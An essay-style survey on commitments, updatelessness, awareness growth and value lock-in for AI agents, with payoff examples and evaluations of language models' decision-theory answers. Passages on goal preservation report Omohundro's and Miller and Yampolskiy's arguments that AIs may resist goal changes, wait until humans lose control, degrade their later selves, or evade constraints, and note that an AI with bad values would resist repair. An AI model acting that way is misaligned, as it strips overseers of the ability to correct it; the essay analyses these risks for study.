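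In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two parties' commitments from escalating into a disaster.

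### A rival who always dares

An agent that decides to be stubborn has to consider how often it will meet someone equally stubborn. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), an essay from a research group that studies conflict between AIs, examines this problem in a version of Chicken. Alice's rival moves first and she sees his move before making hers, but he can predict her policy perfectly.

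A normal predictor chooses whatever is best for him given her policy. If her policy is to dare in every case, he swerves and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve when he dares, he dares and she gets −1. But suppose there is also a stubborn type of predictor who dares whatever her policy is, and let *p* be her prior probability of meeting one. Always daring is then worth

(1 − *p*) · 0 + *p* · (−10) = −10*p*,

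and swerving when he dares is worth −1 against both types. She should therefore choose a policy of swerving if *p* is above 1/10.

An updating agent would swerve whenever it saw the predictor dare, because −1 is better than −10. Normal predictors would foresee this and dare, so the agent would always get −1. If *p* is 2 per cent, an updateless Alice averages −0.2 but crashes in one game in fifty.

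The essay calls the second type "crazy", but the rival doesn't have to be irrational. He may have mispredicted Alice's policy, or daring may be his best option whatever she does. One commenter noted that he might also be an ordinary driver who committed first. On that reading, *p* includes the chance that he has already committed before Alice.

### When a possibility is missing from the prior

Alice can allow for stubborn predictors only if she has thought of them. Suppose she hasn't, and believes that every predictor will swerve if her policy is to dare. She adopts that policy and expects to get 0. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might dare whatever she does. This is *awareness growth*. It differs from ordinary learning because her prior assigned no probability to the new possibility, so she has none to revise by Bayes' rule.

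*Open-minded updatelessness* distinguishes three ways in which an updateless agent could respond:

- *Closed-minded updatelessness*: the agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its policy.
- *Ex-ante-optimal open-minded updatelessness*: the agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, judged by what it is now aware of. From then on, it follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those that fit what it has already done.
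- *Unexploitable open-minded updatelessness*: the agent revises its policy in the same way unless this would let a rival exploit it. In that case, it keeps to a policy it already found acceptable before its awareness grew.

An open-minded Alice still doesn't update on the fact that this predictor has dared. She asks what probability she should have given to a stubborn predictor before the game began. If her answer is 5 per cent, she dares, even though she can see him coming straight at her. Only possibilities she had never conceived of can change her policy, whereas under eventual learning, described in the previous section, she would in time act on ordinary evidence too.

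The table shows what each agent does after the predictor dares, and the value of its policy under the revised prior. In this game, the unexploitable version behaves just like the closed-minded one.

| Revised prior for a stubborn predictor | Closed-minded or unexploitable | Ex-ante-optimal | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Dares, −0.5 | Dares, −0.5 | Swerves, −1 |
| 20% | Dares, −2 | Swerves, −1 | Swerves, −1 |
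| 50% | Dares, −5 | Swerves, −1 | Swerves, −1 |

Closed-mindedness is dynamically consistent, but it can lead to very bad results when the original prior left out something important. It can also leave the agent without instructions, as when a player discovers halfway through a board game that the rules forbid the move she had planned.

### Exploiting an open mind

Once Alice's revised prior for stubborn predictors exceeds 10 per cent, a normal predictor can exploit her. He foresees that if he dares, she will think of the stubborn type and swerve, so he dares. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded driver would have got 0. The unexploitable version prevents this by continuing to dare, but then crashes into every predictor who really is stubborn.

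An agent can be unexploitable without being closed-minded. If Alice had read about stubborn predictors in a newspaper before the game, no rival's move would have caused her to think of them, so she could revise her policy freely.

No version can be both ex-ante optimal and unexploitable in every game. When the revised prior is 50 per cent, swerving lowers Alice's payoff by 1 in the half of games where the predictor is normal and raises it by 9 in the other half. The essay favors the ex-ante-optimal version. If Alice accepts her revised prior, she already believes that occasional exploitation is worth it, and the essay argues that the unexploitable version puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation.

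Kokotajlo objected in the comments that this brings back the commitment race. If agents revise their priors whenever a rival does something they hadn't imagined, rivals will try to surprise them. An agent could commit to an outrageous threat, wait for others to notice it, and rely on them to conclude that they should have planned to give in. He asked how this differs from ordinary exploitation, where a bully threatens someone because they are known to yield.

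The essay's reply was that the open-minded agent is no worse off than one that had thought of everything from the start. A fully aware Alice with the same prior would also have swerved, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of her too. A rival who makes her aware of a possibility is telling her something she would have wanted to know before she committed. Kokotajlo granted that a revised prior may be harder to manipulate than ordinary beliefs, because a trick the agent has already conceived of doesn't change its prior, but he doubted that this solves the whole problem.

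The reply seems right as long as the rival can't affect the probability that Alice gives to the new possibility. If she concludes on reflection that stubborn predictors are rare, she will dare even when a normal predictor imitates one. But if a single display of stubbornness makes her think that such predictors are common, rivals have good reason to fake it.

Another commenter objected that any way of revoking a commitment weakens it. This is true. In ordinary Chicken, a driver who might take back her commitment gives her rival a reason to hold out, and the ex-ante-optimal version has the same weakness against normal predictors. Whether that weakness matters too much depends again on how common the other type is. The essay accepts that an open-minded agent might sometimes choose to become closed-minded, for instance if rivals find a simple policy easier to predict and therefore respect it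 more. The agent might also do so to save computing power, or because it expects to form beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse.

### What probability should a new possibility have?

Alice's decision depends on whether her revised *p* is above or below 1/10, so she needs a way to set it. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) developed the best-known theory of how beliefs should change as awareness grows. Under their theory, an agent that becomes aware of new possibilities keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged.

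Suppose Alice at first thought there was an 80 per cent chance of a normal predictor and a 20 per cent chance of a timid one who always swerves. When she thinks of the stubborn type, the rule requires her to keep the probabilities of the first two in a ratio of four to one. Her probabilities for normal, timid and stubborn predictors could then be 76, 19 and 5 per cent, or 40, 10 and 50 per cent. She should dare in the first case and swerve in the second, but the rule doesn't determine how probable the stubborn type is.

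It may also be wrong about the old possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) object that becoming aware of something can be evidence about how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other. If Alice discovers that a local driving school teaches its pupils never to swerve, she might reasonably conclude that timid predictors are rarer, relative to normal ones, than she had thought.

Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* discusses a counterexample by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob, who is a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so you assign probability one half both to the singer being Bob and to the singer being a tenant. You then realize that Bob might share the flat with another tenant. If you had to keep those two probabilities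 equal, you would have to give the other tenant no chance of being the singer.

Mahtani's case refutes one version of the rule, and Pettigrew adds a counterexample to another. Someone with no relevant information thinks Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. She then learns that there are two kinds of liberal and gives each of the four positions a probability of one quarter, so she now thinks Jan is twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative. Pettigrew finds her new probabilities reasonable because she would have chosen them if she had known about all four positions from the start. An open-minded updateless agent likewise asks what probabilities it would have chosen if it had known from the start about all the possibilities it knows about now.

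But Alice can't rely on dividing the probability equally among types of predictor. If she recognises only normal and stubborn predictors, each gets one half and she should swerve. If she divides normal predictors into ten kinds by temperament, the stubborn type gets only 1/11, just below her threshold, and she should dare. The essay on open-mindedness suggests she could instead consider how her rivals came to be as they are, for example whether evolution would favour a preference for crashing. That gives her some basis for her probabilities, but different agents could still reach different answers.

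Pettigrew also examined six standard arguments for Bayes' rule to see whether they yield a rule for awareness growth. All six support the same norm for learning new evidence, but they support three different norms for awareness growth. One allows any new probabilities, another sets modest limits, and the third ties the agent to its old probabilities more strictly than is plausible. He concludes that reason constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence.

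This is a serious difficulty for open-minded updatelessness, since two careful agents could make the same discovery and revise their commitments in opposite directions. Soto therefore sees open-mindedness as a way to choose better partial commitments, which doesn't remove the trade-off between learning and bargaining power. But a closed-minded agent doesn't avoid the difficulty either, because it acts as if the new possibility had a probability of zero, which is harder to defend than most of the alternatives.

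An agent can also allow for surprises before they happen. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and who give such discoveries a probability and a value. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that she has overlooked something that would lower her payoff from always daring by 30. That lowers the policy's value from 0 to −1.2, so she would do better to plan on swerving. However, this doesn't settle what she should do if she commits to daring anyway and then discovers what she overlooked.

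### Commitments that leave room for revision

Open-mindedness concerns when an agent should drop a commitment. An agent can also design the commitment to do less harm if it proves mistaken. One proposal is to give every commitment a waiting period before it becomes binding. Two drivers who had both committed to daring would then learn of the conflict before either was bound, and either could withdraw. But each would prefer the other to withdraw, so the waiting period can start another race.

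*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes AIs that bind themselves in stages. An AI can commit to a program that responds to its rival's program, rather than to a fixed demand. For example, the program might demand everything if it can prove that the rival would accept this, and otherwise accept no less than half. The AI can also commit only to how it will choose its program. For instance, it might hand the decision to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or adopt norms of impartiality in a document that others can inspect. It can then keep learning before it commits to anything more specific.

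An AI that takes this route is vulnerable while it prepares, because a rival might commit to a high demand first. DiGiovanni suggests that the AI could refuse to learn about the rival's commitments until its own program is ready. Like the driver's blindfold, this removes the rival's reason to commit early. It is also risky, because the rival may do the same, and the two could then unknowingly commit to incompatible demands.

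A delay in communication can produce this result even without blindfolds. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026) gives an example in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can see what the other has done. DiGiovanni proposes to limit the harm with *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to the way agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

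One such change is a conditional commitment to replace a real war with a simulated one. Suppose the resource is worth 100, a war would destroy 40 of it, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each AI then gets 30 on average from fighting. If both have agreed to accept the result of a simulated war, nothing is destroyed and each gets 50 on average. Neither has to lower its demand or agree with the other on what is fair. Like the escape clauses in monetary policy, the agreement leaves the original commitment in place and changes only what happens when keeping it would do great harm.

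The main danger is that agents will demand more once disagreement is less harmful. An AI that would have settled for 50 to avoid a war that left it with 30 has less reason to limit its demands if a failed negotiation also leaves it with 50. Its rival may foresee this and refuse to join the agreement. DiGiovanni therefore considers a condition called *participation independence*, which requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its rival had not joined. To check this, the rival may have to verify what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. The two might also insist on different improvements, which would leave them with another bargaining problem.

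Some commitments are easier to check because nobody has to read anyone's code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements that rest on promises whose breach other players can detect by watching the game. One example is disarmament, in which a player promises not to use certain moves. However, the other players can detect a breach only after it happens.

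DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but he worries that they or their developers will first make crude commitments that rule these improvements out. So an AI that has to commit early should at least leave room for them. This advice seems sound even if the theory of revising priors is unsettled, because an agent can follow it without foreseeing which possibilities it has missed.

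There is little evidence about how AI systems handle such choices. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models played repeated games by submitting programs that their opponents could read. Both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged, so reading a rival's code doesn't guarantee cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes initial work on a more direct test of how readily models make commitments that would unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements.

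## Should an agent bind its later values?

An AI that commits itself to a demand in a negotiation still wants the same things afterwards. It could also change what it wants. For example, it could add a desire for revenge to its goals and let potential attackers see the change, so that they believe it would retaliate even at a loss. Usually, though, the question is whether an agent should stop its values from changing.

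### Choices, beliefs and goals

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it. He asks her to promise not to consent, even if he later changes his mind and asks her to.

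The document binds a later choice, because the older man can't keep the land whatever he believes or wants. To bind his later beliefs, the young man could avoid books that criticise socialism or, like an updateless agent, resolve to act on his present beliefs whatever he reads. To bind his later goals, he could take a drug that made him a socialist for life, if there were one.

Binding an agent's goals affects more of its later choices than other kinds of commitment do. The document covers only the man's land, but a drug that fixed his goals would also affect his votes, his friendships and decisions he hasn't thought about yet. If he comes to resent the document, he can tell his wife why. The drug would remove that warning sign, because he would see nothing to complain about.

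*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) makes a similar distinction for AI. In one of its two models, an agent's actions can change its later policy but not its beliefs or utility function. In the other, they can change the utility function, which in turn changes the policy.

### Why the value of information doesn't settle it

Good's theorem, which supports looking before choosing, assumes that the later self has the same utilities as the earlier one. Suppose the young Russian wants whatever is best for the peasants. He thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that owning the land would help them, which he values at 10, and a 20 per cent chance that it would ruin them, which he values at −10. Keeping the land is worth 0, giving it away irrevocably is worth 6, and waiting to find out whether it would help is worth 8.

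Now suppose there is a probability *q* that he will have lost his ideals by then and will keep the land whatever he finds out. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − *q*), so he should sign now if *q* is above one quarter.

But this calculation uses only the young man's values, and by the older man's values, signing may have been a disaster. Good's theorem compares acts using a single utility function, so it can't determine whose to use.

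Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains why the same problem doesn't arise for beliefs. A person's earlier and later selves all want to believe what is true. If she takes into account what she knows about her other selves' beliefs and then acts on her current ones, they have no complaint, because she has done her best to achieve an aim they share. They would have a complaint if she considered only her current values, at least if there is no truth about values to discover.

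If there is such a truth, a change of values can be a discovery, and it makes sense to wait for it as one would for any other information. Even if there isn't, a person might change her values for reasons her earlier self would have accepted. So it matters why the Russian's ideals would fade.

### Corruption or learning?

The young man calls the person he might become his "corrupted later self". If he is right, he is like someone who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs for them. Parfit thinks the friend may refuse because addiction clouds judgement. But he also asks what the wife should do if nothing clouds her husband's judgement in middle age. Ordinarily, a person of sound mind can release someone from a promise made to him. In the same way, a general who orders an attack and tells his troops to ignore any later order can still call them back.

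Parfit answers that the wife may regard the middle-aged man as a different self from the one she married. On this view, the young man to whom she made her promise no longer exists and so cannot release her from it, just as if he had died.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this argument also undermines the document. If the older man is a different self, the young man has signed away someone else's inheritance, and Parfit himself finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. Beck adds that the wife would also have changed over twenty years, so her promise might no longer bind her. She might even count as the young man's widow rather than the wife whose consent the document requires.

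Beck's main point seems right. Dividing a life into separate selves weakens the young man's authority over the land as much as it weakens the older man's authority over the promise. The case for binding has to rest on something else, such as which man has better judgement.

The older man may have learned something. He may have seen similar gifts fail elsewhere, or concluded that he owes more to his children than he used to think. Suppose that giving the land away is worth 10 if his early ideals are sound and −10 if they are mistaken, and that keeping it is worth 0. Let *s* be the probability that, if he changes his mind, he does so because he has found a real mistake. The document makes a difference only if he changes his mind, and in that case it is worth

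10(1 − *s*) − 10*s* = 10 − 20*s*.

He should therefore sign if *s* is below one half. If giving the land away by mistake would be worth −30, he should sign only if *s* is below one quarter.

He could do better if someone else could tell whether he had a good argument or had merely grown fond of comfort. His wife might consent in the first case and refuse in the second. When *s* is 0.3, the rigid document is worth 4. A version that lets her decide would be worth 7 if she always judged correctly, and still 6 if she were wrong one time in ten. The document already lets her decide, since she can revoke it, but the young man gives up the benefit of her judgement by asking her to promise that she never will.

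### Why an agent might protect its goals

An agent may protect its goals without considering whether they are sound. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would do this unless their designers prevented it. When an agent considers changing its goals, it predicts how it would act afterwards and judges the result by its current goals.

Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a robot that values only chess and would resist being made to value checkers too. It plays 100 games of chess a day, and after the change it would play 50 of each. The changed robot would be just as satisfied, but the present robot counts only chess, so it would see the change as a loss of 50 games. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a formal version of this for an agent that can rewrite itself, and concludes that the agent would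 not change its utility function or its discounting.

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's talk on his paper, describes three exceptions. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own stored utility function, such as a goal that the function have the value zero. It might delete parts of a very long utility function to save memory. Or it might add a desire for retribution to deter attackers, as in the example at the start of this section, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. An agent may also accept a partial change to avoid something worse, as when a defeated military system gives up some of its goals so that the victors don't destroy it.

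In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This may well show that changing one's goals isn't irrational. But an agent built to compare all its actions by their predicted effects on its current goal would still rate most changes to that goal poorly.

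It is less clear how strong the tendency would be. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Gallow found that agents with randomly chosen desires would have a bias towards preserving them, but that this isn't guaranteed. The argument also applies to bad goals as much as to good ones, so even if it correctly predicts what an agent will protect, it gives no reason to think that the goal deserves protection.

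### Rewriting the discount function

An agent that disagrees with its later selves may have to change its utility function to protect its present priorities. Miller and Yampolskiy show how an agent with hyperbolic discounting could do this. It starts by giving a reward *t* days away a weight of 1/(1+t), and replaces this with

1/(1 + t + m),

where *m* is the number of days since the rewrite.

In the example from the first section, the agent planned on Monday to wait for 30 on Wednesday but took 16 on Tuesday. The table shows how a rewrite changes Tuesday's choice.

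| When the agent rewrites itself | Tuesday's value of the 16 | Tuesday's value of the 30 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| On Monday | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| On Tuesday | 16 | 15 | 16 |

The inconsistency disappears because *t* falls by one each day while *m* rises by one, so their sum stays the same for any given date. A reward due *d* days after the rewrite always has a weight of 1/(1+d). The weight now depends only on the reward's date, like the extra weight Strotz put on champagne on his birthday, so the agent has no reason to change its ranking as the date approaches.

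The rewrite also makes the agent more patient over time. After 99 days, waiting one more day for a reward reduces its weight by only about 1 per cent, from 1/100 to 1/101. Without the rewrite, the same wait would still halve the weight.

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that the present self can't simply accept its later self's different priorities, because if it did, they would already be its own. But consistency doesn't show that Monday's priorities are the right ones to fix, because an agent that rewrites itself on Tuesday is just as consistent from then on, and it takes the 16. Whichever self makes the change first imposes its priorities on all later selves.

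They give six reasons why an agent might not rewrite itself:

- Its creators may have made this impossible.
- It may dislike the change itself, or the change may interfere with its other goals.
- It may be able to bind its later self in some other way.
- It may be waiting until humans no longer control it.
- It may have more urgent uses for the few nanoseconds that the rewrite would take.
- It may be unable to rely on a single measure of elapsed time, since clocks run differently at high speeds and near black holes.

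For designers, the most important possibility is probably that the agent has other ways to bind its later self. If they block the rewrite, the agent still disagrees with its later self and may try something cruder. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might reduce its later self's intelligence or corrupt its information, so that the later self follows the old plan for fear of making a worse one. The agent may also be waiting, so designers can't conclude that it doesn't want a rewrite just because it hasn't made one. Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers to choose time-consistent preferences from the start if they can. This would remove the reason for the rewrite, but not the risk of having chosen the wrong preferences.

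### Giving every self some weight

Pettigrew's own proposal is that no single self should decide alone. He treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. The group's utility for an outcome is a weighted average,

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ,

where Uᵢ is the utility of self *i* and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The person then maximises the expected value of U, using her current probabilities.

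In one of his examples, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Her past and present selves value police work at 2 and conservation at 6. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and her later self will value the job at 18. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same, so conservation is worth 6 however her selves are weighted. If her later self has weight *w*, police work is worth 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, which is more than 6 when *w* is above one quarter.

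Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose values, memories and experiences resemble those of the present self. Past selves also deserve some weight if the present self benefits from their sacrifices. Without some preference for similar values, a person could make almost any decision look good by becoming someone who was easily pleased with the result.

In Pettigrew's example of a binding choice, Fernando can irrevocably pledge 10 per cent of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but expects that once retired he will prefer to give the money to his children. Suppose his present self values pledging at 10 and not pledging at 4, while his retired self values them at 2 and 9. Fernando should then make the pledge if his retired self's values get less than about 46 per cent of the weight. Pettigrew thinks he should probably make it, because values so different from his present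 ones should get less weight. If his retired self wanted even more strongly to give the money to his children, his values would differ even more and get still less weight, so stronger desires alone wouldn't settle the decision in his favour.

In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that the theory gives too little guidance, because rationality alone puts almost no limits on the weights. She imagines Fernanda, who wants to spend the 10 per cent on quirky portraits but expects to prefer charity once she retires. Pettigrew's rule of closeness implies that Fernanda should bind herself to buying the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better.

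Burri recognises that Pettigrew could add moral quality to his list of considerations. Pettigrew grants in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) that his view "leaves a lot of wiggle room" about the weights. But if Fernanda has to judge which values are better, her decision depends mostly on that judgement, which she has to make with her current values.

### Should designers lock in an AI's values?

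Value lock-in means fixing an agent's goals so that later reflection or correction can't change them. The case for doing it early is that later changes may make the goals worse. An AI's values could drift through small errors when it modifies itself, or someone could change them deliberately. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or at an arsonist's suggestion.

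The agent's later approval would not protect against a bad change in its values, since an agent that had come to love burning books would be glad it had changed. Pettigrew discusses the same problem with nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein pointed out that if a nudge changes a person's values, she may approve of it afterwards only because it changed them.

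The case against early lock-in is that it also preserves mistakes. Training may give an AI values that its designers didn't intend, or the designers may intend the wrong ones. Lock-in would also prevent changes that the agent had reason to welcome. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less and frivolity slightly more. Parfit points out that most people would welcome some changes in themselves, such as losing their laziness or nicotine addiction.

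Whether it is riskier to lock in an AI's values or leave them open depends largely on whether anyone can correct the AI. Suppose the AI has a 10 per cent chance of starting with bad values. If its designers lock its values in, that chance stays at 10 per cent. Now suppose the designers leave the values open, good values go bad with a probability of 2 per cent per year, and the designers repair bad ones with a probability of *c* per year. The long-run chance that the AI has bad values is then 0.02/(0.02 + *c*).

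| Yearly chance of repairing bad values | Long-run chance of bad values if open | Chance if locked in |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 10% |
| 18% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 29% | 10% |
| 0% | 100% | 10% |

Leaving the values open is better only if correction is good enough. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why goal preservation is a problem. An AI with bad values would have a reason to resist repair, which would lower *c* when the designers most needed it to be high. The designers therefore have to act before the AI's values go wrong, by making it willing to accept correction. The model assumes that corrections are improvements. If the people in control might install bad values, keeping the AI open to correction is less attractive.

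Designers can instead fix a few values firmly, including a willingness to be corrected, and leave the rest open. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, appears to have chosen something like this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and is used in training. Under the constitution, Claude should not override people's ability to correct and control its values or behaviour, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Releases Updated Claude Constitution* (2026). Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's Constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety* reports that Anthropic also calls the constitution a "living document".

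This resembles the Russian's document without the promise, because someone other than the agent can still revoke its terms. The arrangement lets Anthropic repair mistakes in training, but it also makes Claude's values depend on the company's judgement. The constitution states an intention, so it can't show that training has made Claude willing to accept correction.

Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Claude's constitution relies mostly on principles instead of rigid rules, but includes hard constraints such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. The ban is a good candidate for a fixed value by the test applied to the Russian. If an AI came to think it should help someone build such a weapon, manipulation or error would be a far more likely explanation than moral progress, and wrongly helping could do enormous harm.

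## How far do lessons from human planners carry over to AI agents?

Most of the evidence on commitment comes from people, and AI agents differ from people in ways that change when a binding commitment is useful. The most obvious difference is enforcement. People often break their commitments, as more than half of the clients who signed John's instalment contract did, and this limits the harm a bad commitment can do.

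Suppose keeping a sound commitment gains 10 and keeping a mistaken one loses 30. A person keeps half of her sound commitments but only a tenth of her mistaken ones, because she notices when things are going badly. Software that enforces commitments exactly keeps them all. If 10 per cent of commitments are mistaken, the software gains 6 per commitment on average and the person gains 4.2. If 20 per cent are mistaken, the software gains 2 and the person gains 3.4. An AI that can enforce its commitments therefore gains more from the sound ones, but keeping a bad commitment is a greater risk for it than breaking a good one.

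Rules may not bind even an AI perfectly. A rule in code that the agent can't change will bind it, but a written instruction to a language model only makes some acts less likely. Miller and Yampolskiy expect a partly constrained AI to look for ways around its constraints. For example, if a rule depended on elapsed time, the AI might travel near the speed of light to change how much time passed for it.

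People mostly make commitments to guard against a later self who will be tempted. An AI's later self will usually differ from the earlier one by knowing more, which favours flexibility, as Good's theorem implies. But some AIs may also be tempted. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a utility function that emerged unpredictably from an AI's code would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. They also argue that a utility function based on human preferences could inherit people's inconsistency.

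Other parties may be able to inspect an AI, so it can gain more by binding itself, as with the visible desire for revenge mentioned earlier. A rival doesn't need to understand the AI's code, since it can run a copy and watch what the copy does. Even indirect evidence may be enough. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signs of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to decision theory questions, which would be about 34 per cent of the time if they answered at random.

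Copying makes mistakes more dangerous. If 1,000 people each independently have a 10 per cent chance of making a bad commitment, roughly 80 to 120 of them will make one, and the rest can notice the problem and help. If 1,000 copies of an AI share one commitment, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them are bound by a bad one, leaving no unaffected copy to help. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but an AI that will run as many copies has more reason to make commitments that are easy to revise.

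Designers can sometimes undo a commitment that the agent can't. This makes binding the agent safer, much as the Russian's document was safer because his wife could revoke it. It also makes the commitment less useful against rivals, who may try to persuade or threaten the designers instead.

### Do language models have a present bias?

Researchers have begun to use methods from economics to measure time preference in language models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses forced choices between two rewards that differ in size and delay. It aims to fit a discount function to the model's choices, check whether the function is stable across contexts, and compare it with people's. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) notes that researchers have not fully established whether AI assistants share the human bias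 towards the present.

One such choice can show impatience but not inconsistency. A researcher can detect a reversal only by offering the same pair of rewards at two distances in time, as in Laibson's massage example.

Choices about money are also a poor test of impatience in an agent with access to a bank. Miller and Yampolskiy show that anyone who can borrow and lend at an interest rate *i* will discount money exponentially, with a discount factor of δ = 1/(1 + *i*). At 10 per cent a year, $100 now and $110 in a year are interchangeable, however impatient the agent is about other things.

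When a language model is asked to choose between rewards, its answers may not predict how it will act either, since it usually receives neither reward. In the workload experiment described earlier, even people showed no present bias when their choices had only a 10 per cent chance of taking effect. A better test would be to have a model plan a long task, give it a chance to depart from the plan, and check whether it does so when it has learned nothing new.

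### Answers to Newcomb-like problems

There is more evidence on how language models reason about predictors. DTBench, a benchmark from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about a model's own attitudes. According to Epoch AI, random guessing scores 40 per cent on the 407. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of them right.

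The models' own choices are harder to interpret. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test of seven leading models in early 2026. All seven said they would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. The tester then asked whether they would change their answer if the closed box could hold $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes.

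The post treats switching as a sign that a model wasn't reasoning from principle. But evidential decision theory recommends switching unless the predictor is almost perfect. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking only the closed box yields $991 on average, while taking both yields $1,010. Grok 4 worked out roughly these figures and still took one box, so its choice fits its own calculation less well than DeepSeek's does.

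Taking one box in Newcomb's problem doesn't show that a model is updateless, because an agent that follows evidential decision theory and updates on everything it sees would do the same. Counterfactual mugging would distinguish the two kinds of agent, but DTBench contains few questions of that kind. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an Anthropic model's safety report, the benchmark's developers said they tentatively plan to measure updatelessness separately.

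Some models endorse a related theory when asked. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. An agent following this theory treats its decision as the output of a function and chooses the output that would give the best result, taking into account everywhere that function is run. These endorsements don't show that either model would hand over $100 when the theory recommends it.

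The same post shows that training can change these attitudes. Copies of the model Kimi K2.6 played a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. The training process graded each attempt against the others in a group of 16. If eight attempts cooperate and eight defect, a cooperator averages about −0.07 points and a defector about 1.07, so training reinforces defection, even though every copy would score higher if all cooperated than if all defected.

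After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal, and 2 moved the other way. The experimenters designed the setup to produce the effect with few resources, so the result doesn't show how strong the effect would be in ordinary training. But an agent that follows causal decision theory won't make a commitment in order to match an existing forecast. Developers could therefore unintentionally change which commitments an AI is willing to make.

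### Models that settle on an answer too early

The best evidence that current systems hold on to early decisions comes from ordinary conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents.

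One of their problems is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it receives the information about melting will give 3 hours. The correct answer is 5, because he gains only 12 an hour, so the model has to revise its answer when that last piece of information arrives.

On average, the models performed 39 per cent worse when the instructions arrived in pieces. Their best runs were only 16 per cent worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed complete answers too early and then relied too heavily on those answers. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better.

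Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the user's messages. The table gives GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks.

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete, in its original form | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all the pieces again at the end | 76.6 |

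The second and last rows offer a rough comparison between starting afresh and carrying on. In both, the model gets every piece in a single message, but in the last row it also has the earlier conversation, including its own attempts, and it scores 14 points lower. The tasks are short, so the comparison may not hold for an agent that is days into a project and would lose useful work by starting again.

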